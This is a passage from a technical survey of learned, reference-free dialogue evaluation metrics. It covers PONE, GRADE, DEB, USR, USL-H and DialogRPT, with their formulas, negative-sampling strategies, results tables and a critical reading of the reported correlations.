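PONE chooses negatives that resemble the real reply. Lan, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *PONE*, draw a set of random candidates and compute the cosine between each candidate's BERT embedding and that of the real reply. Candidate *i* then becomes the negative with probability

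$$p_i = \frac{e^{\cos_i / t}}{\sum_j e^{\cos_j / t}}$$

The temperature *t* controls how strongly the choice favours close candidates. At *t* = 0.1, a candidate with a cosine of 0.8 is about seven times as likely to be chosen as one with 0.6. For the real reply "I'm an engineer at IBM", this method produced "I used to work as a teacher", while random sampling produced a remark about heavy smoking.

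PONE also adds positive examples, because a recorded conversation contains only one of many possible good replies. A chatbot generates several more replies for each context. Some of these are bad, so Lan and colleagues train the scorer, then repeatedly use it to relabel the generated replies and retrain it on the new labels until the labels stop changing.

On DailyDialog replies from one chatbot, the full method raised BERT-RUBER's Pearson correlation from 0.400 to 0.513. Using only the harder negatives gave 0.417, and using only the extra positives gave 0.504. The extra positives also helped more than the harder negatives in the three other single-turn tests that Lan and colleagues report in detail.

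GRADE also uses hard negatives, and adds a graph of topics. Huang and colleagues extract keywords from the context and the reply and look them up in ConceptNet, a network of everyday knowledge that links related concepts. The graph connects every context keyword to every reply keyword. Each connection's weight is 1 divided by the number of links on the shortest path between the two words in ConceptNet, so words three links apart get a weight of 1/3. A neural network passes information along these connections, giving more influence to close neighbours, and averages the result into one vector. GRADE combines this vector with BERT's embedding of the context and reply to compute the score.

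GRADE uses two methods to select mismatched replies. One searches the training conversations for turns that share words with the real reply and picks a result from the middle of the list. The other draws 1,000 random turns and picks one of the five whose embeddings are closest to the real reply's.

GRADE's choice of negatives mattered more than its graph. On DailyDialog, its average correlation with human ratings was 0.281, which fell to 0.254 without the graph and to 0.215 with random negatives. Using random negatives lowered the correlation for replies generated by a model but made almost no difference for replies retrieved from a collection.

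DEB uses negatives that people wrote to be misleading. Sai and colleagues asked annotators to write replies that reuse words from the context, or related words, but make no sense as responses. For example, after a speaker boasts that 30 push-ups are a piece of cake, one adversarial reply is an offer of a piece of cake before the gym. The annotators wrote five such replies for each of 11,429 contexts.

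DEB itself is a BERT model with further training on Reddit, where Sai and colleagues extracted 727 million real context-reply pairs and added as many random ones. They then fine-tuned it on DailyDialog++ with different negatives and measured how often it correctly classified replies as relevant or irrelevant:

| Negatives in fine-tuning | Accuracy, random negatives | Accuracy, adversarial negatives |
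|---|---|---|
| Random | 88.29% | 66.75% |
| Adversarial | 86.24% | 82.04% |
| Both | 88.67% | 92.65% |

So even after training on hundreds of millions of Reddit conversations, DEB often accepted mismatched replies that shared words with the context. Training it on adversarial replies for just 100 contexts raised the share of such replies it correctly rejected from 45.6% to 70.85%.

Part of that improvement may come from recognising the annotators' style. The adversarial replies average 13.8 words and the relevant ones 10.1, so a model could partly tell them apart by length alone. When Sai and colleagues trained BERT-RUBER's unreferenced half on adversarial negatives only, it classified 87.67% of replies correctly in the adversarial test but only 60.49% in the supposedly easier random one. That gap is hard to explain if the model had learned what makes a reply relevant.

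DEB agrees well with human judgement, with a Spearman correlation of 0.523 on replies from five chatbots, compared with 0.295 without the Reddit training. But the version tested appears to be the one fine-tuned on random negatives, so these results support the Reddit training but provide little evidence about the adversarial replies.

Writing such replies by hand is expensive, and later work automated it. In the same 2021 study of chatbot mistakes, Gupta and colleagues had GPT-2 write a reply from keywords in the right context while conditioning it on a wrong context. A ranking model trained on these replies put the real reply first in 78.8% of adversarial tests, compared with 68.4% after training on random negatives. *Pneg* (2022) describes a simpler method, which prompts a language model with a few human-written examples. Newer evaluators are still tested on adversarial replies, for instance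 in *DRE*.

### What the training task leaves out

All of these metrics learn whether a reply is likely to come next, but a likely reply isn't necessarily a good one. Suppose "I don't know" follows a certain question 1 time in 50 and makes up 1 in 200 turns overall. With random negatives, a perfectly trained model would score it at 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.005) = 0.8, because the training task doesn't penalise dull replies that fit. In practice, poor replies can score even higher. Lan and colleagues show a chatbot that answers a request to say something about itself with "Ok, thank you very much". BERT-RUBER scored this reply at 0.99 and PONE scored it at 0.29, while human raters gave it 0.20 on the same scale.

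These metrics also miss most factual errors. People often answer "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital, so a model can learn that the reply fits. Random negatives don't correct this, because they are usually about a different topic. DailyDialog++ doesn't either, because its adversarial replies are irrelevant rather than false.

Huang and colleagues describe a reply that matched the topics of the conversation and would have suited the turn before last, but didn't fit the latest message. Both GRADE and BERT-RUBER still scored it highly.

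A good reply can also score low because it is unlike the conversations the metric was trained on. DEB's accuracy at separating real replies from random ones fell to 62.74% on Holl-E, a collection of film discussions in which speakers borrow from background documents. Liu, Zhou and Wilson (2021), in *Meta-evaluation of Conversational Search Evaluation Metrics*, found that BERT-RUBER agreed well with people on some collections of search conversations but not on others, and they attribute this inconsistency to its trained half. Dependence on training data probably also explains why Yeh and colleagues found that MAUDE, which trained on PersonaChat, did better than BERT-RUBER on PersonaChat-style conversations and worse on most others.

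## USR and USL-H: combining separate scores for separate qualities

RUBER and its successors are mainly trained to detect whether a reply belongs to its context, so a dull reply that fits can score well. USR and USL-H compute separate scores for several qualities and combine them into one number. A developer can see from the separate scores what is wrong with a reply, and can change their weights in the combined score.

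### USR's sub-scores

Mehri and Eskenazi based USR, an "UnSupervised and Reference-free" metric, on the questions they asked their raters. Before giving an overall score, the raters judged whether a reply was understandable, natural, interesting and a valid continuation of the conversation, and whether it used the background fact supplied with it. USR covers these five qualities with three automatic scores.

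The masked-word score is for understandability and naturalness. Mehri and Eskenazi fine-tuned a small version of RoBERTa on conversations from the collection under test. The program joins the context and the reply, hides one word of the reply at a time, and has the model estimate the probability of the hidden word $w_i$ from all the other words. It then adds up the logarithms:

$$\text{masked-word score} = \sum_{i=1}^{|r|} \log P(w_i \mid c, \text{rest of } r)$$

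Unnatural wording should be improbable and so score low. The published formula has a minus sign in front of the sum, which would give improbable replies higher scores, but the accompanying text describes the score as a likelihood.

The other two scores come from the same RoBERTa model after further training to tell real replies from random ones. One version reads the conversation and the fact, and the other reads only the fact. Each outputs the probability that the reply is real.

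Mehri and Eskenazi also use these retrieval scores to judge whether a reply is interesting. They argue that a generic reply such as "I agree" turns up about equally often as a real reply and as a random one, so the model should give it only about 0.5. The argument holds only if the reply is no more likely in this context than in others, and "I don't know" is more likely after a hard question.

### USR's regression

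To combine the scores, Mehri and Eskenazi fitted a regression that predicts the overall human rating from the five specific ones:

$$\text{overall} \approx b + w_1 m_1 + w_2 m_2 + \dots + w_5 m_5$$

The predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.965 with the overall ratings. Raters were told to base the overall score on their earlier answers, which helps explain the close fit. USR keeps the weights $w_1$ to $w_5$ but replaces each human rating with the automatic score that best matched it.

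USR is therefore only partly unsupervised. Its language models are trained without ratings, but the weights and the choice of automatic score for each quality are based on human ratings.

Mehri and Eskenazi report turn-level Spearman correlations with overall quality of 0.42 on Topical-Chat and 0.48 on PersonaChat. The PersonaChat figure is misleading, because it belongs to one of the retrieval scores. The combined metric has 0.47 in the same table. The column labels also seem to be wrong there. The appendix repeats the numbers with "Pearson" and "Spearman" the other way round, and when Yeh and colleagues recomputed METEOR and BLEU-4 on these replies, their results matched the appendix. With the appendix's labels, the Spearman correlations are:

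| Score | Topical-Chat | PersonaChat |
|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.391 | 0.271 |
| Masked-word score | 0.335 | 0.079 |
| Retrieval score, fact only | 0.322 | −0.045 |
| Retrieval score, conversation and fact | 0.407 | 0.609 |
| USR | 0.422 | 0.412 |

On Topical-Chat, combining the scores raises the correlation with human judgement by only 0.015 over the best single score, and METEOR's correlation is not much lower. On PersonaChat, combining them lowers the correlation from 0.609 to 0.412. Four of the five inputs to the regression there were the same retrieval score, so the fifth, the masked-word score, must be responsible for the drop. Mehri and Eskenazi think the retrieval score did so well because a good PersonaChat reply depends heavily on the conversation and the speaker's assigned character, and the score is computed from both.

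The USR paper recommends the metric for tuning a chatbot, but not as evidence that one chatbot is better than another. It also warns that USR may not work for chatbots that pick existing replies, especially if the chatbot's model resembles USR's own retrieval model, because the two would then probably make the same mistakes.

### The three parts of USL-H

Phy, Zhao and Aizawa (2020), in *Deconstruct to Reconstruct a Configurable Evaluation Metric for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, object to adding up qualities as if they were independent, since an interesting detail does not improve a reply that is off topic. They sort the qualities into three levels. A reply must first be understandable, then make sense in its context, and only then do other qualities make it more likable. Their metric, USL-H, stands for Understandability, Sensibleness and Likability in Hierarchy. In the main version, likability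 means specificity, or how much detail a reply contains.

For understandability, Phy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to tell valid utterances from corrupted ones. They took turns from DailyDialog and changed them at random. Some changes leave the turn valid, because people often leave out small words in conversation. The corruptions are the ones that Sinha and colleagues used for MAUDE. Applied to a reply from the 911 call, the changes might look like this:

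| Change | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | I will send someone right away. | Valid |
| Remove the final punctuation | I will send someone right away | Valid |
| Remove stopwords | send someone right away | Valid |
| Shuffle the words | away someone will right I send | Invalid |
| Drop words at random | will someone away | Invalid |
| Repeat words | I will send will send will send someone right away | Invalid |

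The score *U* is the probability that the reply is valid. One weakness of the training method is that dropping words at random sometimes removes only stopwords, so the same text can be labelled valid in one training example and invalid in another.

The sensibleness score *S* comes from a second BERT model trained on next-utterance prediction, the task of telling the true next turn from a random one. This model reads the reply together with the context, which is only the previous message, whereas BERT-RUBER computes their embeddings separately.

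Specificity uses a third BERT model, which hides each word of the reply in turn. Here the score is the negative log-likelihood of the hidden words:

$$q = -\sum_{i=1}^{|r|} \log P(w_i \mid \text{rest of } r)$$

Rare words are hard to predict, so a reply that contains them gets a high *q*. This is nearly the same quantity as USR's masked-word score, but an improbable word lowers a reply's score in USR, as a sign of bad wording, and raises it in USL-H, as a sign of detail. Either reading can be right, since both a scrambled sentence and a sentence about custard tarts contain words that a model rates as improbable. Phy and colleagues found that word likelihood was a poor guide to understandability because it gave high scores to repetitive replies. A model can easily predict a hidden word if the same phrase occurs again a few words later.

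Since *q* has no upper limit, Phy and colleagues bring it into the range from 0 to 1 with min-max scaling, as Tao and colleagues did for the two halves of RUBER:

$$L = \frac{q - q_{\min}}{q_{\max} - q_{\min}}$$

If the minimum and maximum come from the replies under test, *L* depends on which other replies are in the set. For example, if three replies have *q* values of 10, 20 and 30, their specificity scores are 0, 0.5 and 1. Adding a fourth reply with a *q* of 110 changes the first three scores to 0, 0.1 and 0.2. Because *L* is only one part of USL-H, shrinking the differences in *L* can change which reply gets the highest overall score.

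### The hierarchical formula

The full formula multiplies each level by the ones below it:

$$\text{USL-H} = \alpha_1 U + \alpha_2 U S + \alpha_3 U S L$$

The weights α add up to 1. *L* can be a weighted average of several qualities, such as specificity and empathy. The score is 0 if *U* is 0, and *L* adds nothing to it if *S* is 0.

In early trials this formula proved unstable, because a mistake in *U* affects all three terms. Phy and colleagues therefore assumed that a reply nobody can understand will hardly ever make sense in its context, so that *S* already reflects understandability and *US* is about the same as *S*. This gives the formula they used from then on:

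$$\text{USL-H} = \alpha_1 U + \alpha_2 S + \alpha_3 S L$$

A plain, fitting reply might have *S* = 0.90 and *L* = 0.20. If the three terms have equal weight and the classifier correctly puts *U* at 0.95, the full formula gives 0.66 and the simplified one gives 0.68. If the classifier wrongly puts *U* at 0.10, the full score falls to 0.07 and the simplified score to 0.39.

The assumption behind the simplification is a little optimistic. The sensibleness model is not trained on scrambled text, so it may score such text fairly highly, as the version of MAUDE trained only on mismatched replies did.

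The hierarchy's main effect is on replies that are detailed but irrelevant. Suppose a 911 caller reports a break-in. One chatbot replies "Okay, I'll send someone", and another describes a bakery in Lisbon that won a prize for its custard tarts. With invented sub-scores and equal weights, the results are:

| Reply | *U* | *S* | *L* | USL-H | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting but plain | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.20 | (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.18) / 3 = 0.68 | 0.68 |
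| Off topic but detailed | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.80 | (0.95 + 0.10 + 0.08) / 3 = 0.38 | 0.62 |

Plain averaging gives the two replies almost the same score, because the mention of the tarts offsets most of the irrelevance. In USL-H, that mention adds only 0.08 before the division by three.

The formula also makes sensibleness (*S*) count for more than likability (*L*). With equal weights, raising *S* by 0.1 adds between 0.033 and 0.067 to the score, depending on *L*, while raising *L* by 0.1 adds at most 0.033.

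Some of Phy and colleagues' examples show what the separate parts contribute. Asked about the boarding time, one chatbot replied "Are you trying to act like a real man?" BERT-RUBER scored this at 0, while USL-H gave it 0.33 for being understandable. Another reply said "I'm afraid" five times before ending in "I can't". BERT-RUBER gave it 0.41 and USL-H gave it 0.04. A disadvantage of USL-H is that a reply gets a perfect total only if it scores perfectly on every part. Clear directions to a temple received only 0.78, although the raters answered yes to all three questions about them.

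### The test on 250 replies

To test USL-H, Phy and colleagues split DailyDialog in half and trained chatbots on one half and the metrics on the other. They then collected five replies to each of 50 contexts. Of the five, two came from retrieval models (TF-IDF and the Dual Encoder) and two from models that generate text (a simple neural network and DialoGPT, a version of GPT-2 trained on Reddit conversations). Crowd workers wrote the fifth.

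Four volunteers answered three yes-or-no questions about every reply: whether it was understandable, whether it made sense in the context, and whether it had at least some detail. They also rated its overall quality from 0 to 3, with no further guidance on what the numbers meant. The table shows how well the volunteers agreed, and how closely each part of USL-H followed their answers:

| Question | Kappa between volunteers | Pearson correlation of the USL-H part |
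|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 0.43 | 0.255 |
| Makes sense | 0.61 | 0.627 |
| Has some detail | 0.46 | 0.419 |
| Overall quality | 0.41 | |

The understandability classifier did poorly, and its Spearman correlation was even lower, at 0.137. This may be partly because retrieval models and people rarely produce incomprehensible replies, so the classifier has few to detect.

The volunteers' ratings support the idea of a hierarchy. Sensibleness influenced their overall scores the most, and detail hardly affected the score if a reply made no sense in its context. Phy and colleagues also combined the human answers to the three questions in different ways and compared the results with the overall ratings. The hierarchical formula reached a Pearson correlation of 0.949, compared with 0.804 for a plain average and 0.891 for a geometric mean.

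In one respect the ratings did not fit the theory. Replies that were understandable but irrelevant scored almost as low as incomprehensible ones, so being understandable earned a reply very little by itself. Phy and colleagues blame the volunteers for not considering understandability properly. In much of their analysis they replace the overall ratings with their own hierarchical combination of the human answers. That is a questionable choice, because it builds the metric's formula into the standard it has to meet. Fortunately, they also report correlations with the original overall ratings:

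| Score | Pearson correlation with overall quality |
|---|---|
| Average human | 0.709 |
| USL-H, fitted weights | 0.702 |
| Sensibleness alone | 0.687 |
| USL-H, equal weights | 0.685 |
| Plain average of the three parts | 0.634 |
| BERT-RUBER | 0.580 |
| Weighted average of the three parts | 0.531 |
| BERTScore | 0.210 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.060 |

USL-H tracks human judgement far better than BERTScore and clearly better than BERT-RUBER, but most of its lead comes from its sensibleness score, which alone does as well as USL-H with equal weights. Fitting the weights adds only 0.015. With 250 replies, the 95% confidence interval around 0.702 runs from about 0.63 to 0.76. Comparing the metrics directly on the same replies would be more precise than that interval suggests, but Phy and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

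The test also unfairly favoured the fitted weights, because they came from a regression on the same 250 replies, which predicted the volunteers' overall scores from their answers to the three questions. The bias is smaller than if the weights had been fitted to the metric's own scores, but the weights still reflect the tastes of these four volunteers. A fair test would need new raters and new replies.

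The comparison between the hierarchy and averaging is more convincing. The hierarchy reached a correlation of 0.685, against 0.634 for an equally weighted average. But its formula also gives sensibleness more influence, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from making detail conditional on relevance. The weighted average might have settled this, but weighting lowered the correlation from 0.634 to 0.531, which is puzzling because the regression gave the most weight to sensibleness, the best-performing part.

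USL-H's correlation of 0.702 is close to the human figure of 0.709, but that doesn't mean the metric is nearly as good as a person. The human figure seems to be the average correlation between pairs of volunteers, each with individual quirks. The metric was probably compared with the average rating of all four volunteers, which is less noisy and therefore easier to match.

### Changing the parts

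Phy and colleagues' main claim for USL-H is that it is configurable, meaning a developer can replace one part without rebuilding the rest. They tested this by trying different automatic scores for each part. A better sensibleness score improved the result. Changing the understandability or specificity score made little difference unless they used the human answers, which helped considerably. Better automatic scores for these two parts could therefore improve USL-H, but the available ones were too weak.

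The USL-H paper also says that performance would drop "drastically" with the sensibleness score alone, but its results don't support this. Even against the hierarchical combination of human answers, the standard that favours USL-H, sensibleness alone reached 0.670, compared with 0.695 for USL-H with equal weights.

Next, they replaced specificity with empathy. DailyDialog labels each turn with one of seven emotion categories, including one for no emotion. Phy and colleagues reduced these to "has emotion" and "has no emotion" and trained another BERT classifier to tell them apart. This is a crude stand-in for empathy, since an angry reply also counts as having emotion.

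For the test, DialoGPT generated 100 replies to each of 50 contexts, and each metric picked its favourite. Crowd workers then compared pairs of these favourites and chose the reply that made more sense and showed more understanding of the other person's feelings:

| Empathy version of USL-H against | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 24 | 12 | 14 |
| BERT-RUBER | 19 | 17 | 14 |
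| Sensibleness alone | 22 | 17 | 11 |
| Specificity version of USL-H | 30 | 4 | 16 |

Only the win over the specificity version is clear. If the workers had no preference, a result at least as uneven as 24 to 12 would still occur about 7% of the time, and the other two results are close to even. The test shows that swapping one part changes which replies USL-H selects, but it offers little evidence that the emotion classifier adds much to sensibleness.

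The specificity version lost by much more than sensibleness alone. Picking the top reply out of 100 probably exposes the weaknesses of the specificity score, because some of the candidates will use rare words needlessly. A metric that agrees well with people on an ordinary mix of replies can still be a poor choice for picking the best one.

### Weights from other datasets

Later work tried to find weights that carry over to new data. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *MME-CRS*, describe the winning entry in a competition for dialogue metrics. It uses almost the same recipe as USL-H to train a fluency score, and adds scores for relevance, topic coherence, engagement and specificity. The weight of each score depends on its Spearman correlation $\rho_k$ with human ratings in a set of development data:

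$$w_k = \frac{\rho_k^{\,d}}{\sum_j \rho_j^{\,d}}$$

Scores with a negative correlation get a weight of 0. A larger exponent *d* gives more weight to the scores with the highest correlations, and *d* = 2 worked best. With that value, correlations of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 become weights of 0.76, 0.19 and 0.05.

Zhang and colleagues averaged such weights over several development datasets and applied them to five new ones. The weighted scores had an average Spearman correlation of 0.310 with human ratings, compared with 0.276 for a plain average, and the correlation was higher for all eleven ratings. This is better evidence for fitted weights than the USL-H study offers, because Zhang and colleagues did not use the test data to choose the weights.

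Fit with the context again mattered most. Without the relevance and topic coherence scores, the correlation fell to 0.111, while removing specificity lowered it only to 0.3096. Zhang and colleagues noticed that many test replies were very specific but irrelevant. USL-H multiplies specificity by sensibleness to handle such replies, but MME-CRS only adds its scores.

*Simple LLM Prompting is State-of-the-Art for Robust and Multilingual Dialogue Evaluation* (2023) also learns its weights from data, because datasets use the same name for different qualities. "Coherence" can mean relevance to the previous sentence, sticking to a theme, or even readability. But it doesn't set a score's weight to zero when the score has a strong negative correlation with a quality, as a masked-word score does with fluency, because a low value then reliably points to a good reply.

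Combining scores may also partly cancel out their errors. *FineD-Eval* (2022) suggests this kind of explanation for USL-H's good results on whole conversations, where it did better than some metrics that rely on a single model. On the original 250 replies, however, combining the parts with equal weights did no better than sensibleness alone.

### Separate criteria for LLM judges

Similar questions arise with LLM judges, which often score a reply against a rubric, or list of criteria. *LLM-Rubric* (2025) predicts people's overall satisfaction with a conversation from a language model's answers to eight narrower questions, and its typical error is about half that of always guessing the average rating. Asking the model directly for overall satisfaction was worse than guessing the average. Adjusting those direct answers to each human judge helped only slightly, giving a correlation of about 0.2.

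*Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) criticises most rubric-based judges for giving every criterion the same weight, even though a judgement about tone is much less certain than one about length or format. The weak understandability score in USL-H raises the same problem, because a quality can matter a great deal to people and still deserve a low weight if the program measures it badly.

A hierarchy of criteria doesn't always help. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) grouped criteria into a tree and combined the scores. The combined score picked the answer people preferred 72.6% of the time with one judge model and 71.3% with another. Combining the same judgements in a flat list did slightly better, at 73.2% and 73.0%. This isn't a direct test of USL-H's formula, because the tree groups related criteria rather than making one depend on another.

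A second experiment more closely resembles the instability Phy and colleagues found. The judge model worked down the tree from the top and checked the detailed criteria only in branches where it had flagged a possible problem. If it overlooked a problem at the top of a branch, it missed every fault below. For answers with faults in several branches, one model found exactly the right set 16.4% of the time this way, compared with 23.9% when it checked every criterion separately. The best result, 28.2%, came from checking every criterion and showing the model where each belonged in the tree.

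## DialogRPT: predicting which reply people will upvote and answer

The designers of USR and USL-H had to choose which qualities to measure. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, instead used the reactions of Reddit users, whose votes and replies provide millions of small judgements without paid annotators. They trained a set of models called DialogRPT (Dialog Ranking Pretrained Transformers) on these reactions to find replies that engage people.

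### Width, depth and updown

A Reddit discussion has the shape of a tree, in which every comment answers either the original post or another comment. Gao and colleagues treat a comment as the reply and the chain of messages above it as the context. They measure three kinds of feedback:

- Width is the number of direct replies to the comment.
- Depth is the length of the longest chain of messages below it.
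- Updown is the number of upvotes minus the number of downvotes.

Suppose a comment gets 17 upvotes, 3 downvotes and 3 answers, one of which gets an answer of its own. The comment then has an updown of 14, a width of 3 and a depth of 2.

Width and depth measure nearly the same thing, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86. Updown correlates with them at only about 0.35 and 0.33, perhaps because people who have upvoted a comment see no need to also reply.

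The raw counts are poor measures of quality. Their distribution has a long tail, with a few comments collecting most of the votes and replies. A dull comment in a busy subreddit (a themed forum within Reddit) can get more feedback than a clever one in a quiet subreddit. Early comments also do better than late ones. Readers are influenced by the votes they see, so a comment that gets early votes by luck can end up far ahead of others.

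DialogRPT therefore learns from pairs of replies instead of predicting a count. The two replies in a pair answer the same context and were posted no more than an hour apart, but one got more feedback than the other. Using the same context removes most of the effect of the subreddit, and the time limit reduces the advantage of being early. A reply with more downvotes than upvotes can only be the lower-ranked one in a pair. Social influence remains, because one of the two replies may still get a lucky first vote.

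The paper also requires a clear gap in feedback between the two replies, but according to the documentation for Microsoft Research's *DialogRPT* software, the minimum gaps are "not applied to training". In validation and testing, the winner must lead by at least 20 on updown or 4 on width or depth, and must also rank well above the loser among the replies to that context. The accuracy figures below therefore come from pairs with a clear winner, and accuracy on closer pairs would probably be lower.

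### The pairwise loss

Each ranker uses the GPT-2 architecture and has 354.8 million parameters. Training starts from DialoGPT-medium, which had already learned to generate replies from 147 million Reddit conversations. The ranker reads the context and the reply, and a linear layer turns its output at the last token into a number *h*. A sigmoid function then converts *h* into a score between 0 and 1:

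$$s(c, r) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-h(c, r)}}$$

With $r^+$ for the reply that got more feedback and $r^-$ for the other, the loss for one pair is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{h(c, r^+)}}{e^{h(c, r^+)} + e^{h(c, r^-)}}$$

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct winner. If *h* is 1.2 for the winner and 0.2 for the loser, the probability is 3.32 / (3.32 + 1.22) = 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31.

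Reward models use the same formula, usually called the Bradley-Terry loss. For example, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used it in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* to train a helpfulness model on pairs of answers that expert annotators had compared. DialogRPT's rankers are in effect reward models with Reddit users as the annotators.

Only the difference between the two values of *h* affects the loss. Adding 3 to both leaves the loss at 0.31 but raises the sigmoid scores from 0.77 and 0.55 to 0.99 and 0.96. A score of 0.77 therefore doesn't mean that a reply has a 77% chance of getting upvotes, although *Exploring the Roles of NLP-based Dialog Indicators in Predicting User Experience* (2024) interprets the updown score that way. As with RUBER, scores from different contexts aren't comparable, so an average over many conversations is less reliable than a ranking of several replies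 to one message.

The training set has 133 million pairs from Reddit discussions of 2011 and 2012, but only about 88 million involve feedback: 22.3 million for width, 25.1 million for depth and 40.7 million for updown. The other pairs train a separate classifier, described below. According to Microsoft Research, training used at most 50 tokens per example and shortened longer ones by cutting from the beginning. The rankers were therefore trained on very little of long conversations, or of answers as long as current chatbots often give.

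### Predicting Reddit feedback

For each kind of feedback, Gao and colleagues measured how often a method picked the higher-scoring reply in 5,000 pairs from 2013. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Width | Depth | Updown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse perplexity | 0.571 | 0.557 | 0.560 |
| Length of the reply | 0.595 | 0.543 | 0.531 |
| Average feedback for the reply's words | 0.596 | 0.584 | 0.571 |
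| DialogRPT | 0.752 | 0.695 | 0.683 |

(Reverse perplexity measures how hard it is for a language model to predict the context from the reply. It should be high for a reply such as "I agree", which gives few clues to what came before.)

DialogRPT easily outperforms the other methods, but feedback is still hard to predict. When its rankers ordered all the replies to a context, the Spearman correlation with the true order was only 0.357 for width, 0.317 for depth and 0.295 for updown.

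The word averages give some idea of what attracts feedback. Comments with "lol", "awesome" or "wow" tend to get little. Question words go with longer discussions, and words that address a crowd, such as "anyone" and "guys", go with more direct replies. DialogRPT's scores for five replies to "I love NLP!" (natural language processing) show a similar pattern:

| Reply | Width | Depth | Updown |
|---|---|---|---|
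| Me too! | 0.033 | 0.043 | 0.171 |
| It's super useful and more and more powerful! | 0.054 | 0.164 | 0.296 |
| Can you tell me how it works? | 0.644 | 0.696 | 0.348 |
| Can anyone recommend a nice review paper? | 0.687 | 0.562 | 0.332 |
| Here's a free textbook (URL) in case anyone needs it. | 0.319 | 0.409 | 0.612 |

All five replies are appropriate, and most people would find "Me too!" the least interesting. The textbook offer keeps most of its updown score without the "(URL)", so the ranker isn't just detecting links. But a forum comment has many readers, while a chatbot usually talks to one person, so asking whether "anyone" can recommend a paper makes sense on Reddit but would be odd in a private chat.

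### The human-like classifier

Both replies in each feedback pair are real comments on the same context, so the training data contains almost no irrelevant replies for the rankers to learn to reject. Gao and colleagues tested how often each ranker scored a real reply above a random comment from elsewhere. The rates were 51.7% for the width ranker, 51.2% for the depth ranker and 52.6% for the updown ranker, hardly better than guessing. Popularity and appropriateness are clearly different, since a model can learn to predict popularity while hardly being able to detect appropriateness.

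The remedy was a classifier trained to tell human replies from fake ones. Some of the fakes are random comments, as in RUBER, and the others are replies that DialoGPT generated, each paired with a highly rated human reply. The classifier needed both kinds. When trained only on random fakes, it picked the human reply over a random one 84.3% of the time, but over a generated one only 41.3% of the time, which is worse than chance. Training on both kinds raised the figures to 86.4% and 88.0%. However, because all the generated fakes came from DialoGPT, the classifier may not recognise the output of later chatbots.

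The paper's comparison with reference-based metrics also tests this ability rather than the prediction of feedback. Gao and colleagues took Reddit contexts with more than five real replies, mixed in an equal number of random comments, and had each metric rank them all. They measured the share of real replies that ranked in the top half. Guessing would give 0.5. BLEU scored 0.651, BERTScore 0.685, BLEURT 0.714 and DialogRPT 0.886.

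The reference-based metrics had several other real replies to compare with, which is more than they usually have. DialogRPT's advantage was that the version tested had been trained on exactly this task with data from the same site. That version was the classifier trained on random fakes, which doesn't predict votes or answers, so its lead is good evidence for training on mismatched replies but not for using feedback. The classifier also worked fairly well on other sites and datasets. When picking the one real reply from 20 candidates, it was right 62.1% of the time on DailyDialog, 54.8% on Twitter and 47.9% on PersonaChat, compared with 5% for guessing.

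### The ensemble and human preferences

To score a chatbot's reply, DialogRPT combines the classifier with the three rankers. The reasoning is that a good reply must be human-like and, among human-like replies, one that people prefer. The probability of both is the product of the two probabilities. With $\pi_0$ for the classifier's score,

$$s_{\text{prefer}} = \pi_0 \left( w_{\text{width}}\, s_{\text{width}} + w_{\text{depth}}\, s_{\text{depth}} + w_{\text{updown}}\, s_{\text{updown}} \right)$$

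As in USL-H, the multiplication limits what an irrelevant reply can earn from its other scores.

To fit and test the weights, Gao and colleagues collected 1,000 pairs of machine-generated replies. Five judges looked at each pair and chose the reply they would prefer to send or receive. The results are averages from tenfold cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the weights on nine tenths of the data and tests them on the rest:

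| Score | Accuracy | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse perplexity | 0.548 | 0.094 |
| Three rankers without the classifier | 0.629 | 0.201 |
| Classifier × width | 0.749 | 0.465 |
| Classifier × depth | 0.762 | 0.467 |
| Classifier × updown | 0.760 | 0.470 |
| Full ensemble | 0.792 | 0.518 |

The ensemble did well only with the classifier, which raised its accuracy from 0.629 to 0.792. Using all three feedback rankers instead of one added only about 0.03. The paper's table has no row for the classifier alone, so readers cannot tell how much the 88 million feedback pairs contribute to the final metric. DialogRPT's correlation of 0.518 is not comparable with USL-H's 0.702, because its judges chose between two replies instead of rating each one.

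The fitted weights were 1.0 for updown, 0.48 for depth and −0.50 for width. In the earlier example, the weighted sums, before multiplication by the classifier's score, are 0.26 for the request for a review paper, 0.35 for the bland remark that NLP is useful and 0.65 for the textbook offer. The request gets a lower sum than the bland remark even though it scores far higher on width and depth.

Gao and colleagues take the negative weight to mean that people dislike replies aimed at too broad an audience. This may be true, but the weight is weak evidence for it. Width and depth are so closely correlated that a regression can easily give one a positive weight and the other a negative one, and small changes in the data might alter both. When only one of them was combined with the classifier, width predicted preferences almost as well as depth. They also warn that the best weights may depend on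 the test set and on the judges' instructions.

### Using one ranker by itself

Microsoft Research provides one command for the ensemble and another for single rankers. Microsoft also offers the updown ranker separately in its model catalogue, as *DialogRPT-updown*. A developer who loads only this model to check whether replies are appropriate is using a ranker that could barely tell real replies from random ones, not the metric that reached 0.792.

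Two studies of chatbots for Amazon's Alexa tested the separate DialogRPT models. These chatbots produce several candidate replies at each turn and have to choose one. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Response Selection for Open Domain Dialogue* (Hedayatnia, Jin and colleagues, 2022), annotators marked which candidates were appropriate. Of the five DialogRPT models, the classifier trained to tell real replies from randomly chosen ones did best, and its first choice was appropriate 48.1% of the time. After further training on the annotators' labels, this rose to 64.7%.

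Harrison, Rajasekaran and Walker (2023), in *A Transformer-based Response Evaluator for Open-Domain Spoken Conversation*, measured how often each model's first choice was one that human judges had also picked:

| Method | Share of good first choices |
|---|---|
| Updown | 29% |
| Human versus machine | 38% |
| Human versus random | 43% |
| Width | 46% |
| Depth | 47% |
| Rule-based ranker that tries to stay on topic | 56% |
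| Ranker trained on this chatbot's conversations | 71% |

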